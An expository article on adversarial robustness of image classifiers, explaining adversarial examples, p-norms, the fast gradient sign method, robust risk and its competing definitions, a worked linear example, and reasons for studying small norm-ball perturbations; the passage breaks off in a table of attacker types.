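# Adversarial robustness as small risk in a norm ball around data points

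## What are adversarial examples, and what background does the definition need?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A typical example is a photograph of a pig in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018). After a faint pattern is added, the photograph looks the same to a person, but a neural network labels it "airliner".

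Adversarial robustness is resistance to such changes. In the standard definition, a classifier is adversarially robust if its loss (a number for how wrong its answer is) stays low at each data point and at every input within a fixed distance of it. Researchers developed this definition on image classifiers in the 2010s, and most of the evidence about it still comes from images. The problem remains open, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes mitigating adversarial examples as a well-known challenge that needs more research.

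### Images, classifiers and loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each one becomes a vector $x$ of 784 brightness values from 0 to 1. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, so a 32 by 32 photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset becomes a vector of 3,072 numbers. Each image is a point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and a slight change to the image moves that point a short distance.

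Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks of the kind described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). The network turns $x$ into one raw score per class. The softmax function then rescales the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The scores depend on the network's weights, written $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts.

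The loss compares the prediction with the correct label $y$. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The predicted label changes abruptly when an input crosses a decision boundary, but the loss already rises as the input approaches the boundary, so it is more useful for moving an input towards a mistake.

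Risk is the expected loss over the distribution $D$ of inputs and labels:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\mathrm{loss}(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

Nobody knows $D$ exactly, so training minimises the average loss over a finite sample drawn from it, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), classical learning theory studies how large the sample must be before this procedure comes close to the best predictor available.

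Both quantities are averages over naturally occurring inputs. If $D$ almost never produces a certain input, failing on it completely hardly changes the classifier's risk. Mądry and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples should not be surprising, since the standard training objective does not account for an adversary.

### The gradient with respect to the input

Networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{loss}$, has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training holds the images fixed and repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient.

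An attacker swaps the roles. The weights stay fixed and the image becomes the variable. The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}$, has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased a little. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the first gradient, computes the second one too, so an attack needs no machinery that training does not already use. Mądry and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

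$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathrm{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, the vector of changes that the attacker adds to the image, and $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The restriction to $\Delta$ does real work. Without it the attacker could replace the pig with an actual photograph of an airliner, and the answer "airliner" would be correct.

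### Four measures of size

The most common way to define $\Delta$ is to cap the size of $\delta$, and size usually means a p-norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the sum of the absolute changes, and $p = 2$ gives ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ goes to infinity, the formula approaches the largest absolute change, written $\ell_\infty$. The measure $\ell_0$ counts how many coordinates changed. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its $\ell_0$ size the same, but researchers group it with the norms. The table applies all four to a toy vector and to two changes to an MNIST digit.

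| Measure | The vector (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | All 784 pixels change by 0.1 | One pixel changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ (largest change) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ (Euclidean length) | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| $\ell_1$ (sum of changes) | 0.7 | 78.4 | 1 |
| $\ell_0$ (number of changes) | 2 | 784 | 1 |

The last two columns show that the choice of norm determines which change is larger. The change to every pixel is ten times smaller than the change to one pixel in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but almost three times larger in the $\ell_2$ norm.

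For an image, an $\ell_\infty$ limit caps how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels change. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the sum of the squared changes, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), attacks under these two limits normally change all the pixels and look like a slight blur, while $\ell_1$ attacks change a few pixels strongly and look like salt-and-pepper noise. An $\ell_0$ limit caps the number of pixels changed, but not the size of each change. In the experiments of *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), a strong change to just one randomly chosen pixel often fooled networks on low-resolution images after a few tries.

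None of the four matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Treating pixels as real numbers also causes a practical problem, because image files store them as integers, usually with 256 possible values. A change much smaller than 1/255 can therefore vanish when someone saves the picture. For that reason, *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) recommends measuring distance between integer images instead.

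### The discovery

According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers who named adversarial examples were trying to visualise what deep networks had learned, not studying security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected the background or the structure of the object to change. The changes they found were almost invisible.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published the results in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the perturbation $r$ with the smallest $\|r\|_2$ such that the network assigns the label $l$ to $x + r$ and every pixel of $x + r$ stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for the label $l$, and searched over the weighting to find a small perturbation that produced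 the wrong label.

The method worked on every network and every image tested. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled all of a set of randomly chosen, barely altered photographs "ostrich". One small MNIST network had a test error of 1.64% and made no mistakes on its training images, but perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on those same images to zero. (Multiplying by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels in each image, gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.6.) Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them still got the right label.

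The perturbations also carried over from one network to another, so a quirk of one training run cannot explain them. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained a network on each. They computed adversarial examples for the first network and tested the second network on them. At their original size, the perturbations had a modest effect, giving the second network an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size.

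Attacks on simpler classifiers were already about ten years old. From 2004, Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words gets a spam email past a linear filter. Independently of the work on images, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to evade detectors of malicious PDF files, keeping each altered file within a maximum distance of the original. Their paper, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, appeared at a conference in 2013 and went online later.

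### The fast gradient sign method and the linearity explanation

To explain why such small changes matter so much, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets of the input space, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image, much as rational numbers lie near every real number. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

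The argument starts with a purely linear model, whose score is the dot product $w^\top x$ of a weight vector and the input. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. Suppose no coordinate may move by more than $\epsilon$. The largest possible increase then comes from moving each coordinate by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every coordinate now adds $\epsilon|w_i|$ to the score, and the total is

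$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

for $n$ coordinates with an average absolute weight of $m$. Take $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$. With 100 coordinates the score moves by 0.1, and with 100,000 it moves by 100, although no single coordinate has moved by more than 0.01 in either case. The example keeps the average weight constant as the input grows. If weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the effect still grows, but only like $\sqrt{n}$.

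Deep networks are not linear, but many consist of parts that are nearly so, because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the network's loss, written $J$, with its linear approximation around the image and applied the same reasoning. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes very little compute because it does no search.

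It was also effective. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a step of $\epsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed the answer of the network GoogLeNet. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the error rate of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the full brightness range is plainly visible. The defence is that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

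Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks all learn something close to the same linear classifier, one perturbation should shift their outputs in the same direction. When the maxout network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

The explanation is not literally true, though. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart do not share a region, and that the network was more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. The gradient at the image is still a useful guide some distance away, even across many region boundaries, but this is a weaker claim than linearity.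 Because the guide is imperfect, Mądry and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM and prefer attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

Later work added other explanations. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who perturbed images towards a target class, relabelled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. Nearly every label would look wrong to a person, yet the new network reached up to 63.3% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to predict the class, which we would not expect from the linear account alone.

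### What the attacker knows

FGSM requires the input gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model and may only be able to send it inputs and read its outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

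Restricting attackers to black-box access gives a model only limited protection, because they can train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it with full access, and rely on those examples transferring to the target. Carlini and Wagner give this as a reason to assume a white-box attacker. The definition of robustness also supports this assumption, because it concerns whether a damaging input exists near a data point, regardless of how hard that input is to find.

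The early experiments used different definitions of "near". Szegedy and colleagues minimised the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation, while Goodfellow and colleagues limited its $\ell_\infty$ norm, to 0.007 in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A definition also cannot simply require robustness around every possible input, because some inputs have no correct label. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to a maxout network that classified digits, it assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases, although no digit was correct. A formal definition therefore has to specify how small a perturbation must be, in which norm, and around which points the classifier must withstand it.

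## What exactly does it mean to have small risk in a norm ball?

Ordinary risk averages the loss at the data points themselves. Robust risk replaces the loss at each data point with the highest loss anywhere near it:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $L$ is the loss. The inputs $x+\delta$ that the attacker can reach form the norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. A threat model consists of the norm, the radius and an assumption about what the attacker knows.

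Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, centred their work on this quantity and traced formulas of its kind back to Wald and robust optimisation. They wanted a guarantee that did not depend on any particular attack. A defence tuned against FGSM may fail against a new attack, but if the loss is small at every allowed perturbation, no allowed attack can succeed.

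### Reading the formula

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022) explain in *Adversarial robustness for latent models* that the maximum sits inside the expectation because the attacker sees each data point before choosing a perturbation for it. If the order were reversed, the attacker would have to find a single perturbation that works on all the data, which is harder. Suppose two data points lie on a line at −1 and +1, the classifier correctly answers with the sign of the input, and $\epsilon = 1.5$. Adding 1.5 to both points causes an error only on the left one, and subtracting 1.5 causes an error only on the right one, so a shared perturbation gives an error rate of one half. An attacker who can perturb the points separately can make the classifier get both wrong.

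Robust risk is an expectation over the data distribution, so it measures stability around typical data, as Zhao notes. Absurd answers on noise far from any real image do not raise it. Because the expectation is an average, robust risk can be low even when a few data points are completely unprotected.

The radius is the same for every data point, so an attacker who needs only half of it on one image can't use the rest on another. At $\epsilon = 0$ the formula gives ordinary risk, and its value never falls as $\epsilon$ grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one.

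In the usual set-up, which Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) also follow in *Robust Linear Regression*, the attacker may change the input $x$ but not the label $y$. The loss at $x+\delta$ therefore still compares the prediction with the label of the original image. Most of the disagreement about the definition comes from keeping the label fixed.

The formula omits the valid range of pixel values. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this range by including in the ball only points that belong to the input space. With pixels between 0 and 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, a pixel at 0.95 can move anywhere from 0.85 to 1, and a black pixel can only get brighter. Attack code enforces this range by clipping, which resets any value outside it to the nearest valid one.

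### Robust accuracy and the distance to an error

For classification, the simplest loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its maximum over the ball is 1 as soon as the ball contains a single error, so robust risk becomes a probability:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x+\delta) \ne y\,\big]$$

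This probability is the robust error. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error, the share of data points that the classifier labels correctly throughout their ball. A data point counts as an error if the classifier mislabels any point in its ball, even if the mislabeled region is so thin that a billion random samples would miss it. An attack can miss such a region too, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is correct throughout the ball, and accuracy measured under attack is at least as high as the true robust accuracy.

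A low cross-entropy loss in the ball also limits the robust error. If a network mislabels an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The robust error is therefore at most the cross-entropy robust risk divided by $\ln 2$. For example, if the robust risk is 0.07, an attacker can succeed on at most about 10% of the data points.

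The 0-1 version also has a geometric form. For each data point, take the distance to the nearest input that receives a label other than $y$:

$$d(x,y) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_p : f(x+\delta) \ne y\}$$

A data point the classifier gets wrong has distance zero. Robust accuracy is the share of data points whose distance exceeds $\epsilon$ (leaving aside points at a distance of exactly $\epsilon$). If the correct label is the same everywhere in the ball, the wrongly labelled inputs there belong to the classifier's error set, the set of all inputs it misclassifies. The condition then requires $x$ to be more than $\epsilon$ away from the error set.

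Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, describe the same geometry starting from the classifier's regions. With two classes, 0 and 1, they expand the region where the classifier answers 1 by $\epsilon$ in every direction. The class-0 data points inside the expanded region are exactly the ones an attacker can turn into errors. Doing the same for the other region and class, then adding the two shares of the data, gives the robust error. They also found that expanding a set with a well-defined probability can produce one without, under the usual (Borel) notion of a measurable set. They show that the slightly broader Lebesgue notion removes this problem in Euclidean space, so it has no practical effect on image classifiers.

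### Standard error plus boundary error

Because $\delta = 0$ is always allowed, the robust error includes every mistake on clean data. Zhang and colleagues separate those mistakes from the rest:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{std}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The first term is the standard error, the share of data points that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The second is the boundary error, the share of points that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. Javanmard and Mehrabi get the second term by subtraction and call it the boundary risk.

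In 2022, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was reported as 60%, for an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and no extra training data, with a clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed test data) of 85%. The robust error of 40% therefore consisted of a standard error of 15% and a boundary error of 25%. A network with 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy would have a standard error of 5% and a boundary error of 95%.

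Reducing one of the two terms can increase the other. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, but its standard error is large. Zhang and colleagues used the split to design a training method with an adjustable weight that sets the balance between clean accuracy and distance from the boundary.

### Three things to compare a prediction with

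Definitions in the literature differ on what counts as success when an attacker moves $x$ to $x'$. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts them by what each one compares with the prediction $f(x')$.

The standard definition uses the true label of the original input $x$. Diochnos and colleagues call this the corrupted-instance definition, because the classifier must recover the original input's label from a corrupted version. The prediction-change definition uses the classifier's own prediction at $x$, so it needs no labels. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) uses it as a substitute for robust risk, and extends it to networks with built-in random noise by measuring how far the distribution of outputs moves. The error-region definition uses the true label of the perturbed input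 $x'$, so an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels $x'$ itself.

Zhang and colleagues constructed a small example that separates all three, although they used it for a different purpose. The inputs are spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into ten pieces of length 0.1, and the true label alternates from piece to piece. With $\epsilon$ also set to 0.1, nearly every input is within $\epsilon$ of a piece with the opposite label. We compare a perfect classifier, which always outputs the true label, with a constant one, which always outputs 1.

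| Definition | The attacker succeeds if $f(x')$ differs from | Error of the perfect classifier | Error of the constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the true label of $x$ | 100% | 50% |
| Prediction change | the prediction at $x$ | 100% | 0% |
| Error region | the true label of $x'$ | 0% | 100% |

Under the standard definition, the constant classifier has lower adversarial risk than the perfect one. The perfect classifier correctly changes its answer when the input crosses into the next piece, but the new answer counts as an error because it differs from the original label.

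*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves the same reversal for a much plainer kind of rule than these artificially alternating labels. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, the true label is 1 when three particular bits are all 1, and the attacker may flip one bit. The perfect classifier fails on the one-eighth of strings where all three bits are 1 and the three-eighths where exactly one of them is 0, so its robust error is one half. A classifier that always answers 0 has a robust error of only one-eighth.

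The standard definition can also be too lenient. Diochnos and colleagues found this with classifiers that require more conditions than the true rule. Suppose the true label is 1 when five particular bits are all 1, but the classifier outputs 1 only if those five and fifteen others are all 1. On a typical random string, about ten of the twenty bits are 0, so an attacker has to flip about ten to change the classifier's output. The classifier therefore looks very robust under both the standard definition and the prediction-change definition. But flipping two or three bits is usually enough to make all five relevant bits 1, which changes the true label while the classifier still outputs 0. Only the error-region definition counts this as a failure.

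For these reasons, Diochnos and colleagues favour the error-region definition. So do Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), whose *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* calls it "exact in the ball" and the standard definition "constant in the ball". Their objection to the standard definition is hard to answer in principle, since a perfect classifier surely shouldn't have positive error.

The standard definition is more practical because it requires only the label of each $x$, which a test set already contains. The error-region definition requires the true label of every point in the ball, so for photographs, people would have to label endlessly many altered images. Gourdeau and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage. They add that a computer cannot, in general, check every point in the ball when inputs are real-valued, although it is also unclear how to evaluate the loss exactly under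 the standard definition.

### Why the label has to stay constant

Diochnos and colleagues give conditions under which the definitions agree. If every input in the ball has the same true label as $x$, which they call truth proximity, the standard and error-region definitions coincide. If the classifier is also correct at $x$, the prediction-change definition agrees with both. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) states that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification, though for a given dataset this depends on the radius.

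The distance between classes also determines whether zero robust error is possible. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, the balls around them overlap, and the standard definition requires the classifier to label the overlap both "cat" and "dog". Pydi and Jog note that no classifier can reach zero robust error unless the classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that if the overlapping balls join all the data into one connected region, only a classifier that gives the whole region the same label can be constant within every ball.

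Pydi and Jog prove a further equivalence that makes this limit precise. Suppose an attacker can replace the whole data distribution, rather than perturb points one at a time, as long as each point keeps its label and moves by at most $\epsilon$. Formally, the new distribution of each class lies within $\epsilon$ of the old one in the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance. The robust risk of a classifier equals its highest ordinary risk over all such distributions. Limiting the average movement instead of the movement of every point would give a different threat model, because the attacker could leave most of the data alone and move a few points a long way.

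They also show, under suitable assumptions, that the lowest robust error any classifier can reach equals the lowest ordinary error on the hardest pair of shifted classes. On the line with ten pieces, shifting every class-0 point right by 0.05 and every class-1 point left by 0.05 makes the two classes cover exactly the same places. No classifier can then tell them apart, so the lowest possible error is 50%. The constant classifier's robust error in the table is therefore the lowest any classifier could achieve.

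### Average distance instead of a fixed radius

Some researchers avoid choosing a radius. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measure the $\ell_2$ length of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction at $x$, and then average it over the data:

$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min\{\|r\|_2 : f(x+r) \text{ has a different label from } f(x)\}\Big]$$

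This formula does not use true labels, so a constant classifier counts as perfectly robust, as they acknowledge. They attribute a slightly different version to Szegedy and colleagues, who averaged the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. In that version, an input that is already misclassified contributes zero, so the average is never higher than under this formula.

One of their examples shows that a classifier can be perfectly accurate on clean images even when its average minimal perturbation is small. Each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel of the vertical-line images is also brighter by a tiny amount $a$, and every pixel of the horizontal-line images is darker by the same amount. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the pixels, without using the line's direction. Its average minimal perturbation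 is $a\sqrt{d}$ for images with $d$ pixels. On a 5 by 5 image with $a = 0.01$, that is 0.05, while the pixels of the line have a brightness of about 1. On 2 by 2 images, Fawzi and colleagues compared this classifier with a quadratic one that uses the line's direction. The smallest change that fooled the quadratic classifier visibly altered the line.

Two classifiers can have the same average distance to an error but different robust accuracy at a fixed radius. Suppose every data point is at distance 1 from the nearest error of one classifier, while for another classifier half the points are at distance 0.1 and half are at 1.9. Both averages are 1, but at a radius of 0.5 the first classifier has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second has 50%. Plotting robust accuracy against the radius shows the difference, and the area under that curve is the average distance to a misclassification.

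### The linear case, worked through

The argument behind FGSM solved the attacker's problem exactly for a linear model under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The solution extends to any norm. Let the score be $w^\top x + b$, and let the classifier answer +1 or −1 according to its sign. The margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta$, and the attacker wants this change to be as negative as possible. Since the ball contains $-\delta$ whenever it contains $\delta$, the sign of $y$ makes no difference to the size of the largest fall:

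$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} w^\top\delta \;=\; \epsilon \max_{\|u\|\le 1} w^\top u \;=\; \epsilon\,\|w\|_*$$

The dual norm of the weights, $\|w\|_*$, is the most the linear function can change when its input moves within a ball of radius 1. For a $p$-norm, the dual norm is the $q$-norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This follows from Hölder's inequality, $w^\top\delta \le \|w\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, which holds with equality for some nonzero $\delta$. The classifier stays correct under every perturbation in the ball of radius $\epsilon$ if its margin is greater than $\epsilon\|w\|_q$. The distance from a correctly classified $x$ to the decision boundary is the margin divided by $\|w\|_q$, which Zhao writes as $|w^\top x + b|/\|w\|_q$.

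Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images has 3,072 inputs, weights that are each either 0.01 or −0.01, and a margin of 0.5 on some image. We ignore clipping for now.

| Limit on the perturbation | How the attacker lowers the margin fastest | Dual norm of the weights | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | Move every input by the full amount, against its weight | $\|w\|_1 = 30.72$ | 0.016 |
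| $\ell_2$ | Move in the direction exactly opposite the weights | $\|w\|_2 \approx 0.554$ | 0.90 |
| $\ell_1$ | Spend everything on the inputs with the largest weights | $\|w\|_\infty = 0.01$ | 50 |

At the common $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, about 0.031, the margin falls by 0.031 × 30.72, or about 0.96, from 0.5 to −0.46, and the label flips. The boundary is only about 4/255 away, so a little over half the radius would have been enough. In the $\ell_2$ norm the boundary is 0.90 away, which is also small compared with the $\ell_2$ length of a uniformly mid-grey image, about 28.

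Because the weights all have the same size here, the same perturbation is the shortest route to the boundary in all three norms. It changes every input by 0.016, and the distances in the table are its size in each norm.

Clipping stops the attack only if nearly half of the 3,072 inputs are already at the end of their range and the attack would push them past it. Each input that moves by the full 8/255 lowers the margin by about 0.00031, so the attacker needs 1,594 inputs that are free to move that far.

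Suppose instead that the classifier puts all its weight on one input, with a weight of 0.554. The $\ell_2$ norm of the weights is unchanged, so the $\ell_2$ distance is still 0.90 and the classifier is as robust in that norm as before. But the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights falls from 30.72 to 0.554, which makes the classifier 55 times as robust in $\ell_\infty$. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 now lowers the margin by less than 0.02.

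The dual norm works in the same way for other losses. In linear regression with squared error, the attacker pushes the prediction further from the truth by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, so an error of size $|e|$ becomes $(|e| + \epsilon\|w\|_*)^2$ after squaring. For normally distributed data, averaging gives the formula that Dohmatob and Scetbon use:

$$E(w,\epsilon) = E(w) + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\epsilon\,\|w\|_*\sqrt{E(w)} + \epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

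where $E(w)$ is the ordinary risk. The weights that generated the data minimise $E(w)$, but setting every weight to zero minimises $\|w\|_*$. The most robust model therefore has to compromise between the two.

FGSM's linear approximation extends to any $p$-norm for a neural network if the input gradient replaces the weights in the formula for a linear model. The estimated maximum increase in loss is then $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_q$, but the true maximum can be much higher.

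## Why study small perturbations around data points?

Robust risk assumes an unusual attacker, who receives a randomly drawn image and may change every pixel, but only slightly. Researchers have studied this attacker for four main reasons: security, reliability when nobody attacks, the gap between human and machine perception, and convenience. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the first three as motives for work on adversarial examples in general, and treat convenience as a merit of the norm ball in particular.

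### Security

Anyone who gains from a classifier's mistake has a reason to cause one. Carlini and colleagues mention people who want to get a malicious file past a malware detector, an explicit picture past a content filter, or an advertisement past an ad-blocker. If the altered input looks normal, nobody who sees it will think to report it.

A defence against attackers needs to state which attacks it covers. Mądry and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every allowed attack, and complained that earlier defences did not guarantee protection against any well-defined class of attacks. Carlini and colleagues also argue for a threat model on scientific grounds, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

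This demand is reasonable, but a norm ball is only one way to meet it. Mądry and colleagues used the $\ell_\infty$ ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and left better notions of similarity to future research. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited". They also doubt the field's favourite example, in which someone tricks a self-driving car into misreading a road sign, because few people would make money from doing so.

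### Reliability when nobody attacks

Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so the system will almost certainly look like one that never fails. An attack searches for failures directly. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a strong attack finds none, we have good evidence that unforeseen randomness will not cause one either.

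That evidence covers only random changes that stay inside the ball. A network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel should cope with slight sensor noise, but it may still fail in fog. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but the failure may be so improbable that no user ever encounters it. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that random noise did far less damage than their attacks, so a designer concerned only with random disturbances may not need robustness to every perturbation in the ball.

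*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to whole systems that steer by camera. Researchers can prove stronger safety guarantees for such a system when its vision model is more accurate, and robustly trained models tend to be more accurate on inputs around which their answer is stable. Mangal and colleagues infer that a more robust vision model can make the whole system safer. This is plausible but not established, because the link between stability and accuracy is only a correlation.

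### The gap between human and machine perception

On some tasks, classifiers are more accurate than people on clean data, yet an attacker can reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing with changes that people ignore. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that networks and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. On this view, robust accuracy measures a kind of progress that clean accuracy doesn't measure.

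Mangal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a cat "dog" because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls often appear beside dogs, but nobody would accept one as a reason to call an animal a dog. An adversarial perturbation is a more extreme case because it means nothing to a person and still changes the label. The network must therefore be relying on something that people would reject as a reason.

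In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated how many independent directions images can vary in while a network still confidently assigns them to one class. They generated each image by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 0.9. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class varied in about 10. If the images that a network confidently labels "cat" fill nearly the whole space, one of them will lie close to any photograph of a dog.

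The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the starting points, because the search began from noise, which itself varies in every direction. This problem affects comparisons between networks less. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that robust accuracy was higher where the number of directions was lower. Even for the most robust networks, that number remained far from the figure for photographs.

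This motive holds even if no attacker ever appears, so on the evidence so far I think it is the strongest of the four.

The comparison with people is uneven, though, because an attacker can compute a network's input gradient but not a human brain's. Carlini and colleagues note that people who have only a moment to look also seem to fall for some adversarial examples.

### Convenience

The norm ball defines robustness precisely enough to measure it. Attack code can also enforce the limit with little computation. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it resets any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ to the nearest allowed value, and for an $\ell_2$ limit, it shrinks any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$. Researchers can directly compare results that use the same dataset, norm and radius. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, observe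 that attacks have largely converged on $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, even though researchers increasingly dispute whether these norms are meaningful.

Perturbed images also don't need new labels, because every point in the ball has the same label as the original image if the radius is small enough.

A second neural network could determine whether two images have the same content, which would allow a more natural definition of "similar". Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker could fool this network and the classifier at the same time, so no proof of robustness could rely on the second network's output.

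### Which attackers are confined to small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the most thorough criticism of the security motive in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found well over fifty recent papers on defences that used essentially the rules of robust risk. They looked for real attackers who fit those rules, and classified attackers by the inputs they may submit.

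| What the attacker may submit | Who picks the starting input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that no person can detect | Chance | No compelling case found |
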